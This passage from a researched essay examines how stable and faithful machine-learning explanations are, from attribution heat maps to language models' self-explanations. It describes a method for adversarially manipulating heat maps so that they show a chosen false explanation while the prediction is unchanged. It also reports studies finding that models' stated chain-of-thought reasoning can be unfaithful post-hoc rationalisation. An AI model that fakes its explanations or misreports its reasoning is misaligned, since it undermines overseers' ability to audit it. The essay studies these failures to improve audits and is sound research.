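where *L* is the steepest rate at which the model's output can change. For the max function *L* is 1 and *d* is 2, so the ratio cannot exceed 2.8, and it is actually 1. Lin and colleagues say that in many cases their limits are much looser than necessary. The guarantee also assumes exact scores, so a sampled estimate can move further, and it offers nothing for a random forest, whose steps have no steepest rate.

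The ranking of the two inputs changes in every row of the table, even where the ratio is 1. If applicants received letters with only the main reason, that reason would be *x*<sub>1</sub> for one applicant and *x*<sub>2</sub> for the other under all five methods. This would be fair, since a different input is larger for each applicant.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) tested whether small changes to a photograph could disrupt the explanation of an image classifier's label without changing the label. They used 512 photographs that the network classified correctly and searched for disruptive changes in 300 small steps, changing each pixel by at most 8 units on a brightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 255. They attacked plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that traces differences from a reference image back through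 the network. In one photograph of a truck, the changes moved the area that the explanation marked as most important to a cloud above the truck. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

Their test with random noise is closer to ordinary use than a deliberate search, which shows only what can happen. When they randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

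Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. They took a heat map *h<sup>t</sup>* from some other image and adjusted the picture *x*<sub>adv</sub> to minimise

$$\|h(x_{adv})-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{adv})-g(x)\|^2$$

The first term moves the explanation *h* towards the target, the second keeps the network's output *g* nearly unchanged, and *γ* sets the balance between them. After a few thousand steps, a picture of a dog had the heat map of a cat. In another demonstration, the heat map read "this explanation was manipulated". The experiments covered six explanation methods, with 100 images for each. The classification never changed, and the network's outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

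Dombrowski and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the surface on which the output is constant. For the max function, the points with an output of 0.51 form a right angle with its corner at (0.51, 0.51), and the two points in the table lie on different arms. Moving from one to the other along these arms leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns 90 degrees at the corner. The networks in these experiments have a huge number of such corners, in many dimensions. When the researchers rounded off the corners, the explanations became harder to manipulate.

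These two studies rule out noise in the explanation tool, because none of their methods uses random numbers and both studies checked that the prediction stayed the same. Ghorbani and colleagues say their results do not show that the explanation methods are broken, because a gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs. They attribute the fragility to the network.

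I would not call that a change in the network's reasoning, at least in the everyday sense. A gradient describes the effect of a change too small to see. Someone looking at a heat map of a dog probably wants to know which parts of the picture led the network to recognise a dog, and the answer may hardly differ between two pictures that look the same. The gradient can therefore be accurate and still mislead a reader who takes it as the answer to that question.

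Banks should also be wary of applying these results to loan files. Ghorbani and colleagues show that fragility grows with the number of inputs, because many tiny changes can all push in the same direction. In their simplest model, *g*(*w*ᵀ*x*), moving every input by *ε* in the worst direction changes the importance scores by a proportion of

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^{\top}x)}{g'(w^{\top}x)}$$

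where ‖*w*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the sizes of the weights. If the weights are all equal and their overall length is 1, this sum is the square root of the number of inputs. It comes to 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input values, and to about 4.5 for a file with 20 entries. In this simplest model all the scores grow or shrink together and the ranking survives, so the figures only indicate the scale of the problem. But the experiments agree with the pattern, since explanations were more robust on a dataset of much smaller images.

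### Typos and missing words

Text has more inputs than a loan file and fewer than a photograph. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, measured how often editing a text changes which word ranks as most important. They work at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. They compared two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, which assign a label to a text, with four decoder models from the Qwen and Llama families, which generate text as chatbots do. The encoders have 110 to 125 million parameters and the decoders have 7 to 70 billion.

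Each model classified 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film-review snippets, news items and full-length film reviews. The researchers made six kinds of edit to every text, each at three settings, for a total of 64,800 comparisons across all models. They swapped characters, deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled words, and translated texts into German and back. To explain a prediction, they removed one word at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted label fell. The table gives the flip rates for the top word.

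| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 0.470 | 0.125 |
| Deleted words | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Shuffled words | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027–0.030 | 0.021–0.022 |

The decoders' flip rate was 73.4% lower on average. Among the decoders, it fell with size, from about 0.149 for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 0.083 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues add that in their work on personnel and compliance screening, auditors objected to encoder explanations because correcting a typo could change the stated reason for a risk flag.

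The flips don't come from random variation between runs, because removing words one by one involves no randomness and the decoders used settings that always give the same output. Changed predictions don't explain the gap either, because in cases where the label stayed the same, the encoders' flip rates were still 0.471 and 0.465, against 0.075 to 0.133 for the decoders. So the flips reflect how the models' probabilities respond to the edits, which is what a stability test should measure.

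I am less sure the gap shows that larger models have steadier reasons. A large model often gives its answer a probability near 1, and removing a single word from a long review may not change that probability at all. If every word ties at zero, the study's rule is to pick the leftmost one. The rule then picks the same word before and after most edits, so the explanation counts as stable even though it contains no information. Zhang and colleagues raise the concern that very confident predictions might produce artificial stability, but their check holds only the label fixed, which would not detect these ties.

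The flip rates for deleted and shuffled words may be too high, because the paper's formula compares the positions of the top words. If the software did the same, deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even when the top word stayed the same. The low rate for back-translation is also surprising, since translation can reword a whole text while a swapped letter changes a single word. Zhang and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of model type from that of size, since every decoder was at least 50 times as large as either encoder.

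### Different baselines and different methods

An explanation can change with the choice of baseline, even when the input and the model stay the same. In the table for the max function, SHAP splits the credit almost evenly when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives all of it to *x*<sub>1</sub> when the baseline is (0.5, 0.5). Both sets of scores are exact, but the first accounts for the whole output of 0.51, and the second for the 0.01 by which the output exceeds that of a typical input. In a bank's explanation, changing the baseline can even reverse a reason. Nadia's $4,000 would count in her favour if the baseline were an empty account, but against her if it were an average customer with $9,000.

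Different methods disagree for similar reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Hardly anyone compared the scores. One had seen a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

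The researchers then compared six methods (LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) on four datasets. On the COMPAS data, where a neural network predicted defendants' risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features. It was severe on news texts, where most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position.

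For images, agreement between methods depended on the size of the pieces they scored. LIME and SHAP scored whole regions of a picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001, no better than chance, when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels.

Sampling noise can explain little of this disagreement. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much or used far more samples than recommended, and for COMPAS they calculated SHAP values exactly from all 128 combinations of features. They also applied every method to the same model, so the disagreement has to come from what the methods measure.

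The pattern among the gradient methods supports this. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is probably because the first pair measure slopes, while the second pair multiply slopes by the input's value or its distance from a baseline. If a defendant has no prior convictions, Gradient × Input gives that feature a score of zero, however steeply the predicted risk would rise with a first conviction. The second pair could therefore suit a lawyer who wants to know what produced the score, and the first pair one who wants to know what would change it.

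Practitioners do not seem to choose on these grounds. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and Gradient × Input in 7.0% of the cases where it was. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

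Fourteen participants had run into disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness. These numbers are small, but the reliance on intuition is a concern because a practitioner who goes by intuition would reject an accurate explanation that cited the hour at which an application arrived.

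### Retraining and fine-tuning

A new version of a model can make the same predictions as the old one and still need different explanations. Suppose that balance and income, measured on a common scale, are always equal among real applicants. The bank's old model uses only income and its new one uses only balance, so their predictions match for every real applicant. With a fixed baseline, SHAP gives all the credit to income in the old model and to balance in the new one. With realistic stand-ins, it splits the credit equally between income and balance in both models, because each can be worked out from the other.

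Lin and colleagues prove a general limit on how much retraining can change an explanation. When feature values are replaced with a fixed baseline or other people's values, the explanation can change by at most 2√*d* times the largest gap between the two models' outputs, where *d* is the number of features. That gap is taken over all possible inputs, including combinations that no real applicant has. If the models never differ by more than 0.01 and there are 20 features, the limit is about 0.09. When the replacement values are realistic, the limit depends only on gaps on realistic inputs.

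A bank that wants its letters to stay consistent after a model update may therefore prefer realistic stand-ins. But these stand-ins depend on the applicant's other entries, so explanations can differ more between similar applicants, particularly when one feature almost determines another. They would also hide that the new model ignores income, which an auditor might want to know.

Performance is an even weaker guide to whether explanations will match, since two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) finds that explanations may not be interchangeable between classifiers that use different measures of distance between data points, even when the classifiers perform about equally well.

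Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without saying which method produced them. They trained three image networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, including tuberculosis and COVID-19. They saved each network after training only its final layer and again after fine-tuning all of it, then compared the heat maps for the same X-rays at the two stages. They made the heat maps with two methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, which combine gradients from a late layer in different ways, and used 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table gives the average overlap, which is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights.

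| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 looks most stable under one method and DenseNet201 under the other. Elangovan and Ting present this as a complete reversal, but it looks much less dramatic in their breakdown by class, where the top network changes only for pneumonia, one of the five classes. To balance the classes, they gave tuberculosis 53% of the weight in the overall averages, although it accounts for only 4% of the X-rays in the full test set. In a paired comparison in their appendix, the LayerCAM gap between the two networks shrinks to 0.019, an effect they call negligible. ResNet50V2 comes last in every class under both methods.

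There is better evidence for the more modest claim that the choice of method affects how much instability one finds. On COVID-19 X-rays, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's was about 0.82 with either. A hospital that had tested InceptionV3 only with LayerCAM would have a poor idea of how stable its Grad-CAM++ explanations would be.

Neither method involves chance, so the differences do not come from random variation between runs. Elangovan and Ting attribute them to reorganisation inside the networks, but they did not examine this. They cannot say how much fine-tuning changed what the networks rely on and how much it changed only the maps. What the network relies on probably did change to some extent, at least for InceptionV3, whose F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.77 to 0.96 between the two stages.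 One way to find out would be to cover the areas that each map highlights, before and after fine-tuning, and see whether the prediction changes.

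## Do language models explain similar cases in the same way?

Language models often explain one case with a rule that they don't follow in a similar case. A model may answer that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, and then answer that penguins can't. The attribution scores described in the last section wouldn't reveal this conflict, because they cover only the words in a question, and neither question contains the rule about all birds.

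### Comparing explanations written in words

One way to compare two written explanations is to list the reasons each gives and see whether they match. Suppose a loan officer asks a chatbot about both files. It replies that Nadia's savings would not cover a month out of work, and that Tom has too thin a cushion for emergencies. These replies give the same reason in different words, so someone has to judge whether their meanings match. Reasons that seem to match can also differ, since "a low balance" could mean less than $5,000 in one reply and less than $10,000 in the other. And if both applicants have a low balance and a long loan term, but the chatbot mentions only the balance for one and only the term for the other, both explanations may be true but incomplete.

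The other way is to work out what an explanation implies about further cases and check whether the model answers accordingly. If the chatbot's explanation for refusing Nadia is that a balance under $5,000 is too low for this loan, it should also refuse an applicant with $4,500 and an otherwise identical file. Anyone who can ask the model questions can run this check.

### Counterfactual simulatability

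Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned the second approach into a measure called counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a person who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's answers to related questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, and a "no" counts against the explanation. In a real example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but it also answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

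To apply the measure, Chen and colleagues first had language models write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Three paid annotators then judged whether the explanation logically implied an answer to each one. Annotators could fill gaps with common knowledge. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores, while "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. The researchers dropped questions for which the explanation implied no answer, put the rest to the model and calculated

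$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h_e(x') = o_{x'}\right]$$

Here *C*\* is the set of remaining questions, *h<sub>e</sub>*(*x′*) is the answer that the reader infers from the explanation, and *o<sub>x′</sub>* is the model's actual answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If the explanation is "all birds can fly" and the questions are whether sparrows, gulls, penguins and ostriches can fly, the reader infers yes for all four. A model that answers correctly says yes twice and no twice, so the precision is 0.5 even though only the explanation is wrong.

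An explanation could reach perfect precision by committing the model to almost nothing, as in "eagles can fly because eagles have wings suited to flight". Chen and colleagues therefore also measure generality:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x',x''}\left[\alpha(x',x'')\right]$$

where *α* is the similarity between two of the related questions. A rule about all birds covers a more varied set of questions than a remark about eagles, so it scores higher.

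They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes/no questions that require several facts, and on predicting which of two replies people would prefer. Precision was only about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Explanations written before the answer did not do much better than those written after it. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, which they measured by how factually correct and coherent people found an explanation. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do little to make it more predictable.

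The measure can at least detect bad explanations. When the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But annotators often disagreed about what an explanation implied. Their agreement was 0.50 for the yes/no questions and 0.27 for the preference task, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 80% is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have predicted the answers with no explanation.

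### Predictions with and without an explanation

Newer studies make that comparison. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, researchers had other language models predict a model's answers twice, once with its explanation and once without. They report the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

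where *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 out of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

The researchers turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, such as a patient who may have heart disease or an employee who may resign. Most of the related cases were real records that differed from the original in no more than two features. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations always raised average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11% to 37%). The average gain was highest for diabetes records (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

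Most of these gains seem to come from seeing a sensible argument for the answer, which helps with prediction but gives little information about how the particular model works. The gains therefore do not show that the explanations came from self-knowledge. The researchers also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Depending on the model family, the original explanations had a normalised gain of 30% to 36%, and the replacements 28% to 33%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack, but the replacements produced about nine-tenths of the benefit.

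Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed that principle would have predicted that it would go straight again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

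In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people as well as models. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. They guessed both with and without GPT-4's explanation, and were more accurate with it. The study used 50 original questions with seven follow-ups each.

How much an explanation helped depended on how the follow-up differed from the original. Hong and Roth swapped a key term for a synonym or a broader term, changed words like "all" to "some", altered an assumption, or added background facts. They also used follow-ups written by language models. No kind of change produced the largest gains in every setting. When models did the predicting, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15.

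Part of this improvement may come from models guessing more often. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on the follow-ups with added background, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The models could decline to infer an answer, so the low score may include many unanswered questions.

### Summaries and medical advice

A model's answer to an open-ended request is much harder to predict word for word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore checks only whether the answer contains what the explanation would lead a reader to expect. If the explanation for a news summary is that it had to include the key event and important quotes, the model's summary of another story should include that story's key event and important quotes. The researchers split each explanation into such points and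 define precision as the share that appears in the model's new answer.

Human annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo's explanations had a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 on news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 on medical advice, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the answer. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the measure suits tasks that rely on skill better than tasks that rely on knowledge. A model can summarise most articles in the same way, but its medical advice may change with a single symptom.

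The gap between the news and medical scores may have other causes. The researchers told the model to describe its approach to summaries in general terms but to cite specific details in the medical cases, which may partly account for the gap. People might also have predicted the news summaries well without an explanation, since almost any summary includes the key event, but the researchers did not measure this. Errors in splitting up the explanations may have affected the medical score too. The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo for this step, and it split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones.

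### Unexpected behaviour

The least encouraging results come from *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which looked for things that models do for no obvious reason. The researchers ran models on real users' requests, had another model flag surprising behaviour, and edited the requests to find what caused it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that a short piece of code would produce random numbers from 2 to 9, when they could reach 11. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

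The researchers then tested whether a model's explanation of its own behaviour would help another model, the simulator, predict which edits change that behaviour. Each simulator read the whole conversation and a proposed edit, with or without the explanation. The explainers were Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, and the five simulators ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Before any special training, the explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions.

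Karvonen and colleagues next trained both explainers on tens of thousands of reports from such investigations, which listed the likely causes of a behaviour and the experiments that supported them. The new explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The trained explainers had learned to make confident, specific claims about which edits would matter, and many of these were wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so a misleading explanation could reduce their accuracy more.

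Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the earlier positive findings because the tasks differ. A patient record has few features, so an explanation that names the right one will often be useful. In an open conversation, the cause of a model's behavior could be almost anything, even the label on an input. The choice of models is a less likely reason, since both studies tested Qwen 3 models.

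The selection of cases probably matters too. On the tabular records, explanations borrowed from other models worked nearly as well as a model's own, which suggests that most of the gain came from reasons any capable model would give. Such reasons are unlikely to explain behaviour that investigators chose because it was surprising. A loan officer might therefore find a chatbot's explanations helpful for routine files but less helpful for the strange refusal she most wants to understand.

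### Reversed questions

A simpler test is to reverse a comparison. "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" concern the same facts, so exactly one answer should be yes unless X and Y are equal. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 4,834 such pairs of questions, telling them to reason step by step before answering.

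For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. It answered no in 198 of 200 responses. In one response, it reasoned correctly that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200. In one response, it argued that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Either argument might convince someone who saw only one of the questions.

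To exclude random slips, the researchers drew ten responses to every question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to all questions of the same type, such as which of two films came out later, had to lean at least 5% towards yes or no. The correct answer to the question it got wrong more often had to go against that lean. The table gives the share of pairs they flagged.

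| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (not trained to follow instructions) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
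| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

None of these models dates from 2026, so the rates may not apply to current systems. GPT-5.2, a newer model, produced a similar reversal when choosing between the men and the women, but one example does not show how often this happens.

The rates also understate how often a user could see a contradiction. Suppose a model answers yes to both versions of a question 70% of the time. Its accuracy is 70% on one and 30% on the other, a difference of 40 points, so Arcuschin and colleagues would not flag the pair. Yet someone who asked each question once would get contradictory answers 58% of the time (two yeses in 49% of cases and two noes in 9%). But the researchers deliberately chose obscure films, people and places with fairly close values,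 and models may contradict themselves less on familiar ones.

Small differences near the bottom of the table mean little. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, which is more than the flagged share for nine of the 16 entries. An ambiguous pair will not necessarily meet all three conditions, but ambiguity could account for some of the flags. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's near-perfect result with 1,024 tokens of thinking seems to come partly from declining to answer. For 27% of questions, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer, compared with 6.5% when it could think for longer.

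A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the stated reasoning is unfaithful. The order of the names might affect which facts the model recalls, and its stated reasoning might faithfully follow from those facts. This could explain many of the flagged pairs, because models often changed the facts, for instance by giving the same film two release dates. However, in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the facts stayed the same and the argument changed, as with the river and the salt flat. The researchers also found signs inside the models that they partly leaned towards yes or no before the reasoning began. They conclude that models sometimes choose an answer first and then produce reasons for it, though they call this evidence preliminary.

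### Reruns and rewording

A chatbot can also explain the same case differently from one run to the next. Chatbots usually choose each word at random from a set of likely candidates, and an early choice can change the rest of the explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a single run is therefore not enough to judge whether a self-explanation is faithful.

As with SHAP, variation between runs can look like a difference between applicants. Suppose a chatbot gives Nadia's balance as the main reason for refusal in 60% of runs and her income in 40%. Two runs on her file will give different reasons 48% of the time. If the chatbot gives the same two reasons at the same rates for Tom, one run on his file and one on hers will also differ 48% of the time. The loan officer would need to run each file several times and compare how often each reason comes up.

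Randomness does not explain most of the failures in these studies, though. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* sampled many answers from two models and calculated the gain for a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. This best possible gain was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B, while the actual gain was about 35% for both. Randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's. Arcuschin and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's rate of flagged pairs stayed close to 13% whether they made its word choices more or less random. They also drew many more responses from eight models with low rates, and on average 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions for being flagged.

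A change to a request can alter a model's response even when the meaning stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity may have played some part, but position was the main cause, and the model's explanation, though stable across reruns, never mentioned it.

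People can also word the request for an explanation in different ways. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models for explanations that the researchers could check in a fresh conversation. For instance, a model that rejects a job applicant has to make a small edit to the CV that would change its answer, such as replacing a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then submit the edited CV to see whether the answer changes. They also asked models to list the words they needed for a decision, or to black those words out, and checked whether the models could still decide without them.

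Madsen and colleagues tried several wordings on Llama 2, such as asking what "you" or "a human" would conclude, and their overall findings held. The kind of explanation made more difference, and the best kind varied between models. On film reviews, edits were most faithful for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and blacked-out words for Falcon 40B. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to test the same kind of explanation that users will see. The researchers would treat even one wording that produces unfaithful explanations as a serious problem, because ordinary users may not question what they read.

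### Training models to be consistent

Developers can train models to contradict themselves less. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest penalising a model for giving the same answer to a question and its reverse. Hase and Potts (2026) trained models on altered questions to make their written reasoning more faithful. Karvonen and colleagues report that this method produced a gain of 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions.

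Consistency training won't necessarily make explanations more faithful. If a model claims that all birds can fly but denies that penguins can, training could remove the conflict in several ways. The model could restrict its claim to most birds, which would be an improvement. It could start answering that penguins fly, which would be consistent but false. Or it could give an explanation about eagles' wings that implies nothing about any other bird. Training that rewards only agreement would reward all three changes. It also wouldn't reveal a cause that the explanations never mention. Finding such a cause takes an experiment, such as moving *Phineas and Ferb* to the bottom of the list.

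In a separate test from their work on written explanations, Karvonen and colleagues used the results of such experiments to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially on new conversations and came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which made its predictions from the same transcripts. But when the researchers trained a different model on the same data, it predicted the original model's behaviour just as well as the original model did. The models had apparently learned what an outside observer could also learn from the experiments, and there was no sign that they used private knowledge of their own workings.

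## Can explanations be made more stable, and should they have to be?

Developers can make almost any explanation more stable, but most ways of doing so risk making it describe a different function from the one the model computes, or making the advice in it stop working. Whether regulators should require stability depends on what people will use the explanations for.

### The case for a requirement

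If Nadia and Tom are alike in every way that matters for a loan, it seems only fair for the bank to give them the same reasons. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) describe two patients with identical symptoms, similar backgrounds and the same diagnosis. A clinician would expect similar factors to have influenced the model in both cases. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that a single explanation may be so brittle that it gives people a false sense of understanding.

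But matching reasons can be false. *ExSum* (2022) illustrates the conflict with a decision tree, a model that works through a series of yes-or-no checks. Suppose the bank's tree first refuses anyone with a balance below $4,005, then anyone else who wants too long a loan. Nadia's letter, which cites her balance, and Tom's, which cites the length of his loan, are then both correct. To make the letters match, the bank would have to falsify at least one of them, which would hide an arbitrary cut-off that applicants might want to challenge. *ExSum* still counts stability as a virtue, because people find it harder to learn general patterns from a model that behaves erratically.

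People also need reasons that last long enough to act on. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) points out that both the model and other parts of a person's file may change before the person can follow an explanation. If Nadia saves for two years, she will be 34 when she reapplies and may earn a little more. Advice that reverses after such small changes is no use to her. But stability alone would not protect her. She also needed to hear about both obstacles the first time, because with the tree above, she could deposit $10, apply again and receive Tom's letter.

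An auditor checking a letter will probably start by rerunning the software. If the reasons change, as Alice's did, the auditor can't tell whether the bank sent the software's first reasons or picked more convenient ones from a later run. Nadia would have the same difficulty if she contested her refusal. This is a strong argument for repeatability, but it does not show that similar applicants should get similar reasons. A loosely worded requirement could also be abused. Elangovan and Ting warn that a developer could report only the attribution method that makes a model look stable, and they want makers of medical devices to specify the method when they apply for approval.

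### Explaining the model or the world

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that stability matters to the extent that people want explanations to reveal real patterns in the world. An engineer debugging a model only needs to know what its mathematics does, even if that is strange. But a lender who uses explanations to learn why borrowers default needs them to be stable. Balances and incomes contain small errors, so a conclusion that depends on a $10 difference is suspect. Similar events also usually have similar explanations, except in chaotic systems.

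Hancox-Li also extends the argument to agreement between methods, arguing that several partly independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. If three methods each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, there would be only a 0.8% chance that all three were wrong. But LIME and SHAP are far from independent, since both work by altering the inputs to the same model. If the model has learned a false pattern, the explanations from both may accurately reflect it.

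Comparing models gives better evidence about the world than a stable explanation of one model. Hancox-Li cites a study by Dong and Rudin, who looked at many almost equally accurate models of the COMPAS data. Models that relied less on race relied more on criminal history. A perfectly stable explanation of one model could therefore show that race hardly matters, while an explanation of another showed the opposite. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reports that such ambiguity is inevitable when models learn from limited data, and warns business researchers that an accurate model's explanations may not match the relationships that produced the data.

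In a refusal letter, the bank may only need to explain what this particular model did with Nadia's file. Hancox-Li accepts that such an explanation need not reflect any pattern in the world. If the bank also advises her on how to become a safer borrower, it is making a claim about borrowers in general and should check whether its other plausible models support that claim.

### Fixed seeds and averaged runs

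The easiest way to make the explanation stable is to fix the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. SHAP then draws the same sample every time. Alice gets the same three factors whenever the bank reruns her file, though they are no more accurate than before.

A fixed seed can hide errors. For the function max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) from the earlier section on attributions, suppose SHAP always uses the same ten orders and adds *x*<sub>1</sub> first in seven of them. At (0.51, 0.50), the scores are 0.36 and 0.15, although the exact scores are 0.26 and 0.25. At (0.50, 0.51), they are 0.35 and 0.16, although *x*<sub>2</sub> should now rank first. The two explanations look stable because they have the same error. An auditor should therefore ask for results from several seeds.

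Averaging an explanation over many runs reduces its random error, and using four times as many runs roughly halves that error. Averaging can't remove differences that come from the model or the explanation method.

### Smoothing the explanation

By averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input, SmoothGrad softens the jump in the max function's gradient between (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51). If each input receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the larger input in a share of the copies equal to

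$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.51-0.50}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.53$$

where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The averaged gradient is therefore about (0.53, 0.47) at one point and (0.47, 0.53) at the other, and the Lipschitz ratio falls from 100 to about 6.

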